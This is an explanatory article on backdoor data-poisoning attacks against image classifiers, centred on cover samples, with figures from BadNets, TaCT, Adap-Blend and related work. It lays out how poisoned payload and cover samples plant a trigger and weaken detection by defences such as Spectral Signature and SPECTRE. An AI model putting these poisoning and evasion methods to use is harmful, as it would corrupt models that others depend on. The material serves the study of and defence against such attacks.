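# Cover samples in backdoor attacks on image classifiers

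## How poisoned training data plants a trigger

A backdoor attack makes an image classifier give an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in a picture. On pictures without the trigger, the classifier works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem. The most studied method is data poisoning, in which the attacker slips altered pictures into the training data. In the simplest version, every altered picture carries the trigger and a false label. Attackers can also add cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.

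An attacker can plant a trigger in a traffic-sign classifier by pasting a small yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of stop signs in photographs, labeling the images "speed limit" and adding them to the training set. A network trained on this set still classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, but it classifies a stop sign with the square as a speed limit. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out this attack in *BadNets* with a dataset of 8,612 images of American signs. Their network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network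 classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker in *BadNets* trains the network for a client, and can therefore change the training settings or even edit the finished weights by hand. In the poison-only threat model, the attacker can only alter or add a small part of the training data. The victim then trains the network from scratch, and the attacker has no further influence on it until showing it the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) give examples of possible attackers: malicious data curators, malicious crowdworkers, or anyone who has compromised a source from which the victim collects data.

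Papers differ on how much the attacker knows. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) assume the attacker can access the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm. In *Demon in the Variant*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), the attacker knows the architecture and the training settings, but not the learned weights or the data that other people contributed. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), assumes the attacker knows nothing about the model or the rest of the training set. Even so, about 50 poisoned pictures in a face-recognition training set of some 600,000 were enough for the trigger to succeed more than 90% of the time.

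So not knowing the model doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. But in every version, a poison-only attacker can influence the network's internal computations only through the choice of pictures, alterations and labels. An attacker who controls training can act on those computations directly, by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the network for representing poisoned and clean pictures similarly.

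### Samples, classes and rates

Pasting the square is a simple operation on pixels. Tang and colleagues write it as

$$A(x) = (1-\kappa)\cdot x + \kappa\cdot\delta$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $\delta$ is the trigger pattern and $\kappa$ is a mask that fixes how strongly the pattern shows at each pixel. For an opaque sticker the mask is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. A mask of 0.2 over the whole picture would instead lay a faint image across the entire sign.

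The target class is the class the attacker wants the network to assign to triggered pictures, here "speed limit". A source class is one whose pictures the trigger is meant to redirect, here "stop". Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, use the term payload sample for a training picture that carries the trigger and the false label of the target class. The backdoor is source-specific if the attacker wants the square to work only on stop signs, and source-agnostic if it should work on any sign. The square on the stop sign is a dirty-label attack because it uses false labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep their original labels, and the network has to learn the backdoor without any open contradiction between picture and label (*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, 2026).

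Three rates describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures from the source classes (those whose pictures the attack is meant to misclassify) that the network assigns to the target class. The false-trigger rate is the same share for triggered pictures from other classes. Tang and colleagues report the last two as the "targeted misclassification rate" and the misclassification rate outside the source class.

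Suppose the test set has 1,000 signs, of which 100 are stop signs, 100 are speed limit signs and 800 are something else. The counts below are invented.

| Test pictures | Number | Outcome counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signs, no square | 1,000 | Correct class | 960 | Clean accuracy 96% |
| Stop signs with the square | 100 | "Speed limit" | 97 | Attack success rate 97% |
| Other signs with the square | 800 | "Speed limit" | 96 | False-trigger rate 12% |

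The 100 speed-limit signs stay out of the last two rows, because for them "speed limit" is the right answer.

Two published attack success rates are comparable only if they are measured on the same kind of picture. For a source-specific backdoor, the rate covers only pictures from the classes the attack is aimed at. If the attacker had wanted a source-agnostic backdoor, the rate would cover all 900 signs outside the target class, and the same network would score 193 out of 900, or about 21%. The general formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures from the whole test set, which suits a source-agnostic attack but would badly understate the success of a source-specific one.

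### Why payload samples end up apart from clean ones

A neural network processes a picture in layers. The last layer usually takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of them. That list is the picture's latent representation. In the notation of *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), the output is $\operatorname{Softmax}(W^{\top}\hat{x}+b)$, where $\hat{x}$ is the latent representation, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets of the last layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In ResNet-20, a small network on which Qi and colleagues ran their main experiments, the list has only 64 entries, so each picture corresponds to a point in a 64-dimensional space.

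Because the last layer only compares weighted sums, it labels a picture "speed limit" whenever the picture's point falls anywhere in a certain large region. Two pictures can therefore share a label while their points lie far apart. Payload samples and real speed-limit signs tend to be separated in this way, a tendency called latent separability.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues' intuition is that the network gives real speed-limit signs and payload samples the same label for different reasons. It labels a real sign as a speed limit because it detects the features of speed-limit signs. It labels a payload sample that way because it detects the square together with the features of a stop sign. Since the network bases its decision on the latent representation, this difference should show up there.

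Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the size of the gap, which they call heuristic and complementary. One is that the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the features of a stop sign add 10 points to the "stop" score and 2 to the "speed limit" score. To fit the false label, the square has to add more than 8 points to "speed limit", even for the clearest stop signs in the payload. Training therefore pushes the network towards a very strong internal signal for the square, which real speed-limit signs don't carry.

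The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut. Spotting a yellow square is a separate task from recognising signs, and a much easier one. Nothing about the payload samples forces the network to connect the two tasks, so it fits those samples with a separate rule ("square, therefore speed limit") that ignores the sign. On this view, it would be surprising if the two kinds of picture ended up in the same place, since the network handles them by unrelated rules.

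There is fairly direct evidence that the network takes a shortcut and links the trigger alone to the target class. Tang and colleagues poisoned a traffic-sign dataset with 200 payload samples, all from a single class, which made up 0.5% of the training pictures. If the network had learned the combination of that sign and the square trigger, the trigger should have worked only on that class. Instead, 54.6% of triggered test pictures from across all the classes went to the target class. When they pasted the trigger onto random pictures that belonged to no class, 98.7% went to the target class. The gap between the two rates also seems to fit the shortcut explanation, because a real sign has features that favour its own class, while a random picture has few features that compete with the trigger.

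The separation appears inside the network and is hard to find in the pictures themselves. Tran and colleagues tried to pick out poisoned pictures from the raw pixels and failed, because ordinary pictures of one class already vary so much that a small mark is hard to detect. The mark stood out in the network's representations. In one experiment, they added a single grey pixel to pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". Including these pictures with the real birds shifted the average representation by only 6.2, compared with its length of 78.8. But the largest singular value, which measures how far the points spread along their most stretched direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. Similarly, some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of Gu and colleagues' sign detector became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

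Latent separability is a tendency, though, and its strength depends on the trigger. Qi and colleagues measured it on small colour photographs with the silhouette score, which is higher the more distinct two groups of points are. With 150 payload samples, the score was 0.47 for an opaque patch and 0.26 for a faint image blended over the whole picture. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the two groups may not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. Yet the groups did separate in the planes and birds example, where the trigger was also a single pixel. This discrepancy may partly depend on how separation is measured. Tran and colleagues found a clear gap along the direction in which the vectors varied most, but the vectors' lengths overlapped substantially.

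A defender who distrusts a dataset can train a network on it, collect the latent representations of all the samples that share a label, and look for a small group that is separate from the rest. The defender then deletes that group and trains a new network on the remaining samples.

### CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

Most of the evidence on cover samples comes from two public datasets. One is CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 10 classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. The 150 payload samples that Qi and colleagues use by default are 0.3% of the training set, but about 3% of the images with the target label. These samples produced an attack success rate of 99.9% with an opaque patch as the trigger and no cover samples. Clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% without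 poisoning.

GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, is closer to the example of the yellow square. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues cut its pictures from about ten hours of video filmed from a moving car (*Man vs. Computer*). It has 43 classes, and Hugging Face lists 39,209 training and 12,630 test images. The classes differ in size, so the same number of payload samples can be a small share of one target class and a large share of another. The pictures come in runs of 30 that show the same physical sign as the car approaches, so the training set contains only about 1,300 different signs. A source-specific backdoor with one source and one target class leaves 41 other classes in GTSRB on which the trigger might misfire, compared with eight in CIFAR-10.

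Both datasets are small by current standards, as is common in this field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they reran some of the defences on harder datasets, good results on the easy ones often did not carry over.

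## What a cover sample is

In the stop-sign attack, every picture with the yellow square has a false label. An attacker can also paste the square on more signs and keep their correct labels. For example, a yield sign with the square and the label "yield" is a cover sample. Cover samples seem at first to work against the attacker, because they are evidence that the square does not mean "speed limit".

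### Definition and names

Let $A(x)$ be the picture $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ its correct label and $t$ the target class. A training set with cover samples has three parts:

$$D_{\text{clean}}=\{(x,y)\},\qquad D_{\text{payload}}=\{(A(x),t): y\neq t\},\qquad D_{\text{cover}}=\{(A(x),y): y\neq t\}$$

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines the payload and cover parts in almost the same way, but omits the condition $y\neq t$. Without that condition, a speed-limit sign with the square and the label "speed limit" would belong to both parts, because its label is correct and it still links the square to the target class.

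Qi and colleagues' labelling rule has the same overlap. They add the trigger to a set of pictures from all classes, keep each picture's correct label with probability $\eta$ (the "conservatism ratio"), and otherwise change the label to the target class. If a picture is already in the target class, its label is the same either way. If an attacker draws 300 pictures at random from the ten equal classes of CIFAR-10, about 30 will already be in the target class. The paper's abstract limits the correctly labelled samples to other classes, which seems the more sensible reading.

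The cover ratio is the number of cover samples per payload sample. It equals $\eta/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the conservatism ratio. Qi and colleagues use $\eta=1/2$ in an attack with a faint blended image (Adap-Blend) and $\eta=2/3$ in one with small patches (Adap-Patch), so the cover ratios are 1 and 2. In one set of experiments on traffic signs, Tang and colleagues used lower cover ratios, from 0.05 to 0.5, with payload samples making up 2% of the training data and cover samples between 0.1% and 1%.

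Cover samples have several names. Tang and colleagues call them "cover images" and the classes they come from "cover labels". Qi and colleagues draw theirs at random from all classes, with no source class set apart, and call them "regularization samples" because they are meant to penalise the network for learning too strong a signal for the trigger. Mo and colleagues use the name "Laundry" for the technique, including both designs, and credit Tang and colleagues with the first study of it.

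In the stop-sign example, the possible training pictures look like this:

| Picture | Label | Kind of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, no square | Stop | Clean |
| Stop sign, yellow square | Speed limit | Payload |
| Yield sign, yellow square | Yield | Cover, from outside the source class |
| Stop sign, yellow square | Stop | Cover, from the same class as the payload |
| Speed-limit sign, yellow square | Speed limit | Clean-label poison |
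| Stop sign, blue triangle | Stop | Wrong trigger, correct label |

### Clean-label poison

Clean-label poison also has correct labels, but all of it comes from the target class, so the square appears only with the label "speed limit". Cover samples pair the square with other labels too.

A square on ordinary speed-limit signs would, on its own, teach the network very little. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, restricted a standard attack to pictures from the target class. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. They explain that the network can recognise these pictures by their ordinary features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. They got the attack to work by first making the pictures harder to recognise. One method used a generative model to shift each picture slightly towards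 another class. The other added small perturbations that raised the error of a separately trained classifier.

An attack with cover samples is still what Abbasi and colleagues call a dirty-label attack, because the payload samples have false labels, which a defender can look for. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and used it to rank a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its picture. Roughly 20 of the 100 poisoned pictures were among the 300 worst fits. Adding cover samples shouldn't change this ranking much, because the ranking classifier never trains on them.

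### Wrong triggers with correct labels

Some attacks use training pictures that carry a pattern similar to the trigger, but not the trigger itself. In *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), the trigger is a slight warp of the whole picture, too subtle for most people to notice. During training, about 10% of pictures get this exact warp and the target label. Another 20% get the warp with random noise added to it, and keep their correct labels. Without these noise samples, the network learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, which made the backdoor easy to detect. With them, the CIFAR-10 network assigned 99.55% of pictures with the exact warp to the target class, and correctly classified 93.55% of pictures with a noisy warp.

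Noise samples make the network respond more selectively to the pattern, but the exact warp still always comes with the target label. Cover samples contradict the payload by pairing its own pattern with other labels.

The regularization samples in Qi and colleagues' attacks are also cover samples, even though they carry only a weakened trigger, such as one faint patch out of four. The attacker saves the stronger version for test time, so the payload samples carry the same weakened patterns during training. The payload samples have the target label, while the regularization samples keep their correct labels, which makes them cover samples.

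An earlier attack comes closer to the boundary. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a second network to generate a different trigger for each picture. In its cross-trigger mode, a picture gets the trigger generated for another picture and keeps its correct label. A pattern can therefore appear with the target label on one picture and a correct label on another, much as with cover samples. However, each pattern is meant to work only on the picture it was made for, so the cross-trigger samples carry the wrong trigger. A fixed yellow square is the right trigger for every sign, so cover samples that use it don't differ in this way from poisoned ones. The trained network correctly classified 88.16% of cross-trigger pictures on CIFAR-10 and 96.80% on GTSRB.

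In both attacks, and in *LOTUS* by Cheng, Tao and colleagues, the attacker controls the training process. *LOTUS* combines the two kinds of sample. It divides the pictures of one source class into groups and gives each group its own trigger. The training objective includes pictures from other classes that carry one of these triggers and keep their correct labels. These are cover samples, though the paper doesn't use the term. Cheng and colleagues also tried giving pictures the trigger of a different group, with correct labels. This stopped single wrong triggers from working, but a picture that carried both its own group's trigger and another one was still classified as the target class. They therefore added pictures with two such triggers to the training data, also with correct labels.

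### Label-smoothed poisoning

Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, also leave some triggered pictures with their correct labels. Individually, these pictures fit the definition of a cover sample if they come from outside the target class. To decide which labels to keep, Qi and colleagues use the same probability for every picture, while Peng and colleagues calculate a separate probability for each one.

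They first train a classifier on clean data. Let $\alpha$ be the probability it gives that a picture belongs to the target class, and $\beta$ the probability the attacker would like the victim's network to give once the trigger is present. The attacker then changes the label with probability $p$, where

$$\beta=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,p$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6. A picture that looks nothing like the target class ($\alpha=0$) gets the false label with probability 0.6. A picture that is already ambiguous to the classifier ($\alpha=0.5$) needs less influence from the false label, so it gets that label with probability 0.2. The aim is to make the classifier favour the target class only slightly, because many defences check for overconfident predictions.

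In practice, the probabilities may not vary much. Peng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.6 or to the classifier's highest class probability plus 0.1, whichever is lower. A classifier's predictions are usually very confident on pictures from its own training set, so for most pictures outside the target class $\alpha$ should be close to 0 and $p$ close to 0.6. The training set would then resemble one of Qi and colleagues', with a cover ratio of about two thirds. However, Peng and colleagues plant several triggers at once to make up for the weaker effect of each, while Qi and colleagues strengthen the trigger at test time.

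The label smoothing poisoning in *LSP Framework* (2024) uses no cover samples. Every triggered picture gets a list of probabilities as its label, with the target class highest and all the others equal, so none keeps its correct label. Peng and colleagues considered such labels for their own attack but rejected them because most datasets accept only one class per picture.

### The effect depends on the payload

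An image's contents and label alone determine whether it is a cover sample, but the payload samples in the same training set affect what the network learns from it.

If the yellow square appears on many kinds of sign, always with the correct label, the network learns to ignore it. Defenders can use this to repair a network that already has a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) describes a defence that reconstructs possible triggers from the network and offers several ways of removing the backdoor. In the version that Qi and colleagues tested, the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to a small set of clean pictures and trains the network on them with their correct labels, so that it unlearns the backdoor. These pictures are in effect cover samples, with a reconstructed trigger in place of the original. When the trigger was an opaque patch, this defence cut the attack success rate from 99.9%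 to 1.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.3%.

If the payload consists of stop signs and the cover samples are yield signs and other signs from outside the source class, the network can fit all the data by checking for both the square and a stop sign. The cover samples therefore restrict the trigger to stop signs.

If the cover samples are stop signs too, some stop signs with the square are labeled "speed limit" and others are labeled "stop". No rule based only on the square and the type of sign can fit both, so the cover samples conflict with the payload. Qi and colleagues' random draw creates this conflict in every class outside the target class, because each one supplies both payload and cover samples.

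### Whether cover samples count as poison

Tang and colleagues include cover samples in the contaminated share of a training set, so they report 2.1% for an attack with 2% payload and 0.1% cover samples. Qi and colleagues count only the payload as "malicious". They argue that regularization samples can't plant a backdoor by themselves and don't cause latent separation.

The choice affects how one compares attacks. Adap-Blend adds 150 payload samples and 150 cover samples, for a total of 300 pictures. Adap-Patch adds 150 payload samples and 300 cover samples, for a total of 450. Tang and colleagues' attack already uses 150 of each, and the other attacks add only 150 payload samples.

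To check whether this was unfair, Qi and colleagues reran five of the other attacks with 300 poisoned samples each. They tested four defences that look for separate groups of latent representations: Spectral Signature (by Tran and colleagues), Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE. The table gives the elimination rate (the share of poisoned samples each defence removed), first with 150 poisoned samples and then with 300.

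| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Spectral Signature | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 98.0% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 99.1% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Faint blended image | 53.8% → 67.0% | 0% → 85.3% | 0% → 94.7% | 96.4% → 98.7% |
| Invisible trigger, different for each picture | 63.5% → 19.3% | 0% → 0% | 91.8% → 97.0% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Input-aware trigger | 87.8% → 72.3% | 30.6% → 95.7% | 62.9% → 96.3% | 99.8% → 100% |
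| Clean-label | 94.4% → 100% | 33.3% → 100% | 66.7% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

With 300 samples in each competing attack, SCAn and SPECTRE each removed at least 94.7% of the poison every time, so a larger total doesn't help those attacks evade these two defenses. Qi and colleagues say that more payload samples generally make an attack easier to detect. That is mostly right, but Spectral Signature did worse against two of the attacks after the increase, and much worse against one. The control matches only Adap-Blend's total, since none of the competing attacks got the 450 samples that Adap-Patch uses.

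The count matters to defenders because some defences require an estimate of the amount of poison. For Spectral Signature, the defender supplies an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, and the method deletes 1.5 times that many pictures from every class. Qi and colleagues count only payload samples when setting this bound. For 150 payload samples, the defence deletes 225 pictures from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 4.5% of the training set. If the defender also counted cover samples, it would delete 9% for Adap-Blend and 13.5% for Adap-Patch.

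The payload count suits the way the defence works, because all the mislabelled pictures are in the target class, while the cover samples are spread over the other classes under their own labels. But a real defender doesn't know the payload count. They probably know at most how many pictures came from a source they don't trust, and that number would include both payload and cover samples. Such a defender would delete more pictures than Qi and colleagues did, and so might catch more of the payload but lose more clean data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) provides some evidence for this from models of computer code. The attack success rate after the defence was on average 24.45% lower with a removal percentage of 15% than with 10%, although 10% worked better in some cases.

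The share of poison removed also depends on which classes the defender deletes from. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports a test of SPECTRE in which one class held 1,499 of the 1,500 poisoned samples. When the defender deleted the 2,728 samples with the highest scores in the whole training set, SPECTRE found 23.3% of the poison, because its scores aren't comparable between classes and most of the deletions fell in other classes. When the defender deleted the same number of samples from the poisoned class alone, SPECTRE found 80.5%.

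A defender who counts cover samples as poison has reason to look for poison in every class, and could waste deletions across all of them. Deleting cover samples while missing the payload could even help the attacker, because cover samples weaken the trigger's effect. Missing the cover samples does no harm if the payload is gone. If a defence deletes all 150 payload samples of Adap-Blend and none of its 150 cover samples, half of the triggered pictures are still there, but nothing in the remaining data would teach a network to link the trigger to the target class.

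## How cover samples restrict a trigger to its source classes

An attacker may want the yellow square to make the model classify stop signs as speed limits without affecting other signs. Using only stop signs in the payload mostly fails to restrict the trigger in this way. When Tang and colleagues took the payload from a single class in their GTSRB test, the trigger still made the model assign more than half of all test pictures to the target class.

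A trigger that also works outside its source classes can expose the attack. Tang and colleagues imagine a face-recognition system that identifies a dishonest system administrator as the CEO when the administrator wears the trigger. If the system identifies everyone who wears the trigger as the CEO, somebody will probably notice. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) add in *CASSOCK* that people can accidentally set off a source-agnostic backdoor by wearing glasses that resemble the trigger.

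### Why payload from one class spreads to the others

Suppose every training picture with the square is a stop sign labelled "speed limit". A network can fit these pictures with the rule "a square means speed limit" or "a square on a stop sign means speed limit". The two rules give different labels only for squares on other signs, and the training set has no such pictures, so the network can take the shortcut of detecting the square alone. *L-RED* (2020), a paper on finding backdoors in trained networks, similarly suggests that the network may learn the trigger independently of the source classes.

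Adding more payload samples from the same class doesn't restrict the trigger to that class. Tang and colleagues varied the number of payload samples and the number of classes the samples came from, and averaged each result over five runs. The table shows how many triggered test images from all classes combined were classified as the target class.

| Payload samples | All from one class | From several classes |
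|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.6% | – |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (2 classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (3 classes) |
| 800 | – | 78.2% (4 classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (5 classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (10 classes) |

Using ten times as much payload from one class made the spread somewhat worse. Taking the 2,000 samples from ten classes made it much worse, and counting the source classes themselves explains only a little of that increase. (If all classes were the same size, leaving out the ten source classes would still give about 95%.) If the networks had relied on the square alone, the number of source classes would have made no difference. So they seem to have learned something about the source class even without cover samples, but not enough to confine the trigger to it.

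In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) added 1,000 automobile images that carried a trigger and were labelled "truck" to the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained 25 networks with a four-pixel trigger and 25 with a faint chessboard pattern, then put the trigger on test images from the other eight classes. Many of the networks classified images from at least some of those classes as "truck" at a high rate. Xiang and colleagues call this collateral damage and attribute it to some classes' resemblance to the source class. Whenever their detection method identified the wrong source class, that class had a collateral damage rate above 88.4%.

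This explanation differs from the one in *L-RED*. The damage should reach every class if the network learns the trigger independently of the source class, but should fall mainly on classes that look like the source if resemblance matters. The two explanations are compatible, since the square could push every sign towards "speed limit" and push signs that look like stop signs further.

### The targeted contamination attack

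Tang and colleagues posted a solution to the attacker's problem in 2019 and published it in 2021 as the targeted contamination attack, or TaCT. The attacker only has to contribute data:

1. Choose a trigger, a source class, a target class, and one or more cover classes from among the rest.
2. Make payload samples from pictures of the source class.
3. Make cover samples from pictures of the cover classes, using the same trigger.
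4. Add both groups to the data on which the victim will train a network in the usual way.
5. After training, show the network something from the source class with the trigger on it.

The cover samples are meant to make the backdoor depend on both the trigger and the source class. Tang and colleagues also intended the attack to make payload samples harder to detect.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) uses the same method to reduce collateral damage and calls it a mixed label attack. The attack is essentially TaCT, generalised to allow several target classes, though the paper describes it as novel.

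### Counting the training errors

Counting training errors shows why the cover samples should help. In GTSRB, a payload of 2% of the training data is 784 pictures, and 1% is 392 cover samples. This example assumes that the payload consists of stop signs, that the cover samples are yield and no-entry signs, and that the network correctly classifies every picture without a square.

| Rule | Errors on 784 payload samples | Errors on 392 cover samples | Total | Total without cover samples |
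|---|---|---|---|---|
| A square means "speed limit" | 0 | 392 | 392 | 0 |
| Ignore the square | 784 | 0 | 784 | 784 |
| A square on a stop sign means "speed limit" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without cover samples, the broad rule and the narrow rule both make zero errors. Adding cover samples favours the narrow rule, because the broad rule now gets 392 pictures wrong. But the broad rule is still better than ignoring the square. If a network has trouble detecting the combination of square and stop sign, training will still favour the broad rule over no backdoor, and the trigger will still activate the backdoor on other signs.

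A much smaller number of cover samples would also break the tie, and they may affect training more than the error count suggests. Training usually minimises a loss rather than the number of errors. The loss for each picture is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, so a confident mistake adds a large loss. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of the 39,209 clean pictures. Their combined loss is about 394. If the network follows the broad rule with great confidence, it might give the correct label of a cover sample a probability of only 0.001. Each such sample then adds a loss of 6.9, and 39 of them (0.1% of the training set) add about 269. In this invented example, the cover samples account for about 40% of the combined loss on clean and cover samples.

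### How far the false-trigger rate fell

Tang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB with a single source class. They kept the payload at 2% of the training data and raised the share of cover samples from 0.1% to 1%. The counts in the table are approximate.

| Cover samples | Approximate number | False-trigger rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39 | 12.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
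| 0.2% | 78 | 8.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 0.3% | 118 | 7.6% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| 0.4% | 157 | 6.0% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.5% | 196 | 5.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| 0.6% | 235 | 4.8% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.7% | 274 | 4.7% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| 0.8% | 314 | 4.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| 0.9% | 353 | 4.8% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| 1.0% | 392 | 4.7% | 98.0% | 96.5% |

The attack success rate stayed between 96% and 98% with no clear trend, and clean accuracy stayed close to the 96.4% of a network trained without poison. So restricting the trigger had little downside for the attacker here, apart from requiring the extra pictures.

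Most of the benefit came from the first 39 or so cover samples. The series has no run with 2% payload and no cover samples, but in the earlier tests with a single source class, 59.9% of triggered pictures went to the target class with 1.5% payload and 63.2% with 2.5%. Those figures include pictures from the source class, which the false-trigger rate leaves out. If the source class is of average size, removing its pictures lowers the figures by only about one percentage point, so the false-trigger rate without cover samples would have been around 60%. The first 0.1% of cover samples cut it to 12.1%, and the next 0.9% lowered it by only another 7.4 points.

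Adding cover samples beyond 0.6% made almost no difference. Ordinary mistakes can't explain much of the remaining 4.7%, because the network misclassified only 3.5% of clean test pictures, and those errors could go to any wrong class, not just the target. This comparison matters because *L-RED* counts misclassification as collateral damage only when it is well above the normal confusion between two classes.

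Tang and colleagues give only the average false-trigger rate, 4.7%, so it is unclear which signs account for it. If the 41 classes outside the source and target were equal in size, a trigger that always worked on two of them and never on the other 39 would have a rate of 4.9%. A trigger that worked on about one picture in 20 in every class would have nearly the same rate. Xiang and colleagues' results make an uneven distribution across classes seem more likely, although their networks had no cover samples.

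The choice of trigger also affects how well the attack works on images from the source classes. In tests with 2% payload and 1% cover samples, Tang and colleagues tried four triggers on GTSRB, CIFAR-10, a face dataset and ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. Three of the triggers had attack success rates between 93.4% and 99.3%, while the fourth reached only 81.4% to 84.6%. In other CIFAR-10 tests, the rate was 98% when the trigger had a fixed position and 76% when its position was random. There was no matching attack without cover samples, so neither result shows that they caused the lower rates.

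### Protection for classes without cover samples

If all the cover samples are yield and no-entry signs, the network could also learn that a square means "speed limit" on every sign except those two. This rule makes no errors on the training data either, but the trigger would still work on most of the other signs.

Tang and colleagues' networks probably didn't learn such a rule. With 0.1% cover samples, there was on average less than one for each of the 41 classes outside the source and target, yet the false-trigger rate fell by about four fifths. If all of these samples had come from just two classes, as in Tang and colleagues' later GTSRB tests, and only those two had gained protection, the rate would have stayed at around 57%. They don't report a separate rate for the classes that supplied no cover samples, so the protection of those classes is an inference from the average.

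A likely explanation is that the network uses the same square detector for every sign. If cover samples make the square by itself weaker evidence for "speed limit", they make it weaker everywhere. A simple model of the scores shows how this could work. Let the square add $a$ points to the "speed limit" score on any sign, and up to $c$ more if the sign looks like a stop sign. The trigger then succeeds on picture $x$ when

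$$a + c\,m(x) > g(x)$$

where $m(x)$ measures the resemblance to a stop sign, from 0 to 1, and $g(x)$ is the lead that the correct class would have over "speed limit" without the square.

Suppose the lead is 8 points for a typical sign. Without cover samples, $a=9$ and $c=0$ fit the payload, and the trigger works on every such sign. Cover samples from yield signs, which we can treat as not resembling stop signs at all, require $a$ to be less than 8. The network can fit both the payload and the cover samples with $a=3$ and $c=6$. Stop signs with the square then get 9 points, enough to overcome the lead, while yield signs with the square get only 3. A roundabout sign that never appeared with the square in training also gets 3, so it keeps its correct class.

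The network could instead keep $a=9$ and learn to subtract points on yield signs and no-entry signs, but it would then need a separate exception for each cover class, while a single stop-sign term handles all of them. This suggests an attacker should do better by spreading the same number of cover samples over more classes, although Tang and colleagues didn't test that.

In this model, the restriction can fail in two ways. If a sign looks 90% like a stop sign, the square adds 8.4 points, which is enough to change the answer. If a sign looks so much like a speed limit that its correct class leads by only 2 points, the 3 points from the square alone are enough. Cover samples from yield signs would do little about either problem. The attacker would need cover samples from the confusing classes to teach the network a finer distinction.

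### Where the restriction fails

False triggers were more common in later tests. Wang and colleagues built a standard attack with one source class, a small square as the trigger, and cover samples from classes other than the source and target. Averaged over six runs, the false-trigger rate was 5.6% on MNIST, 13.7% on CIFAR-10 and 15.1% on GTSRB. The attack success rates were 97.2%, 92.8% and 93.4%, respectively. The GTSRB false-trigger rate is about three times Tang and colleagues' 4.7%, but the experiments used different networks, image sizes and amounts of poison, so it's hard to say which of these caused the gap.

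Wang and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a face-recognition network, with sunglasses as the trigger, one person as the source and another as the target. When they held the false-trigger rate at 0%, the attack succeeded only 48.7% of the time. They suggest that the task was too complex for the network to learn opposite responses to the same glasses. Face recognition doesn't always pose this problem, since *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) reports false-trigger rates of 0.6% to 1.7% for a face-recognition attack with cover samples.

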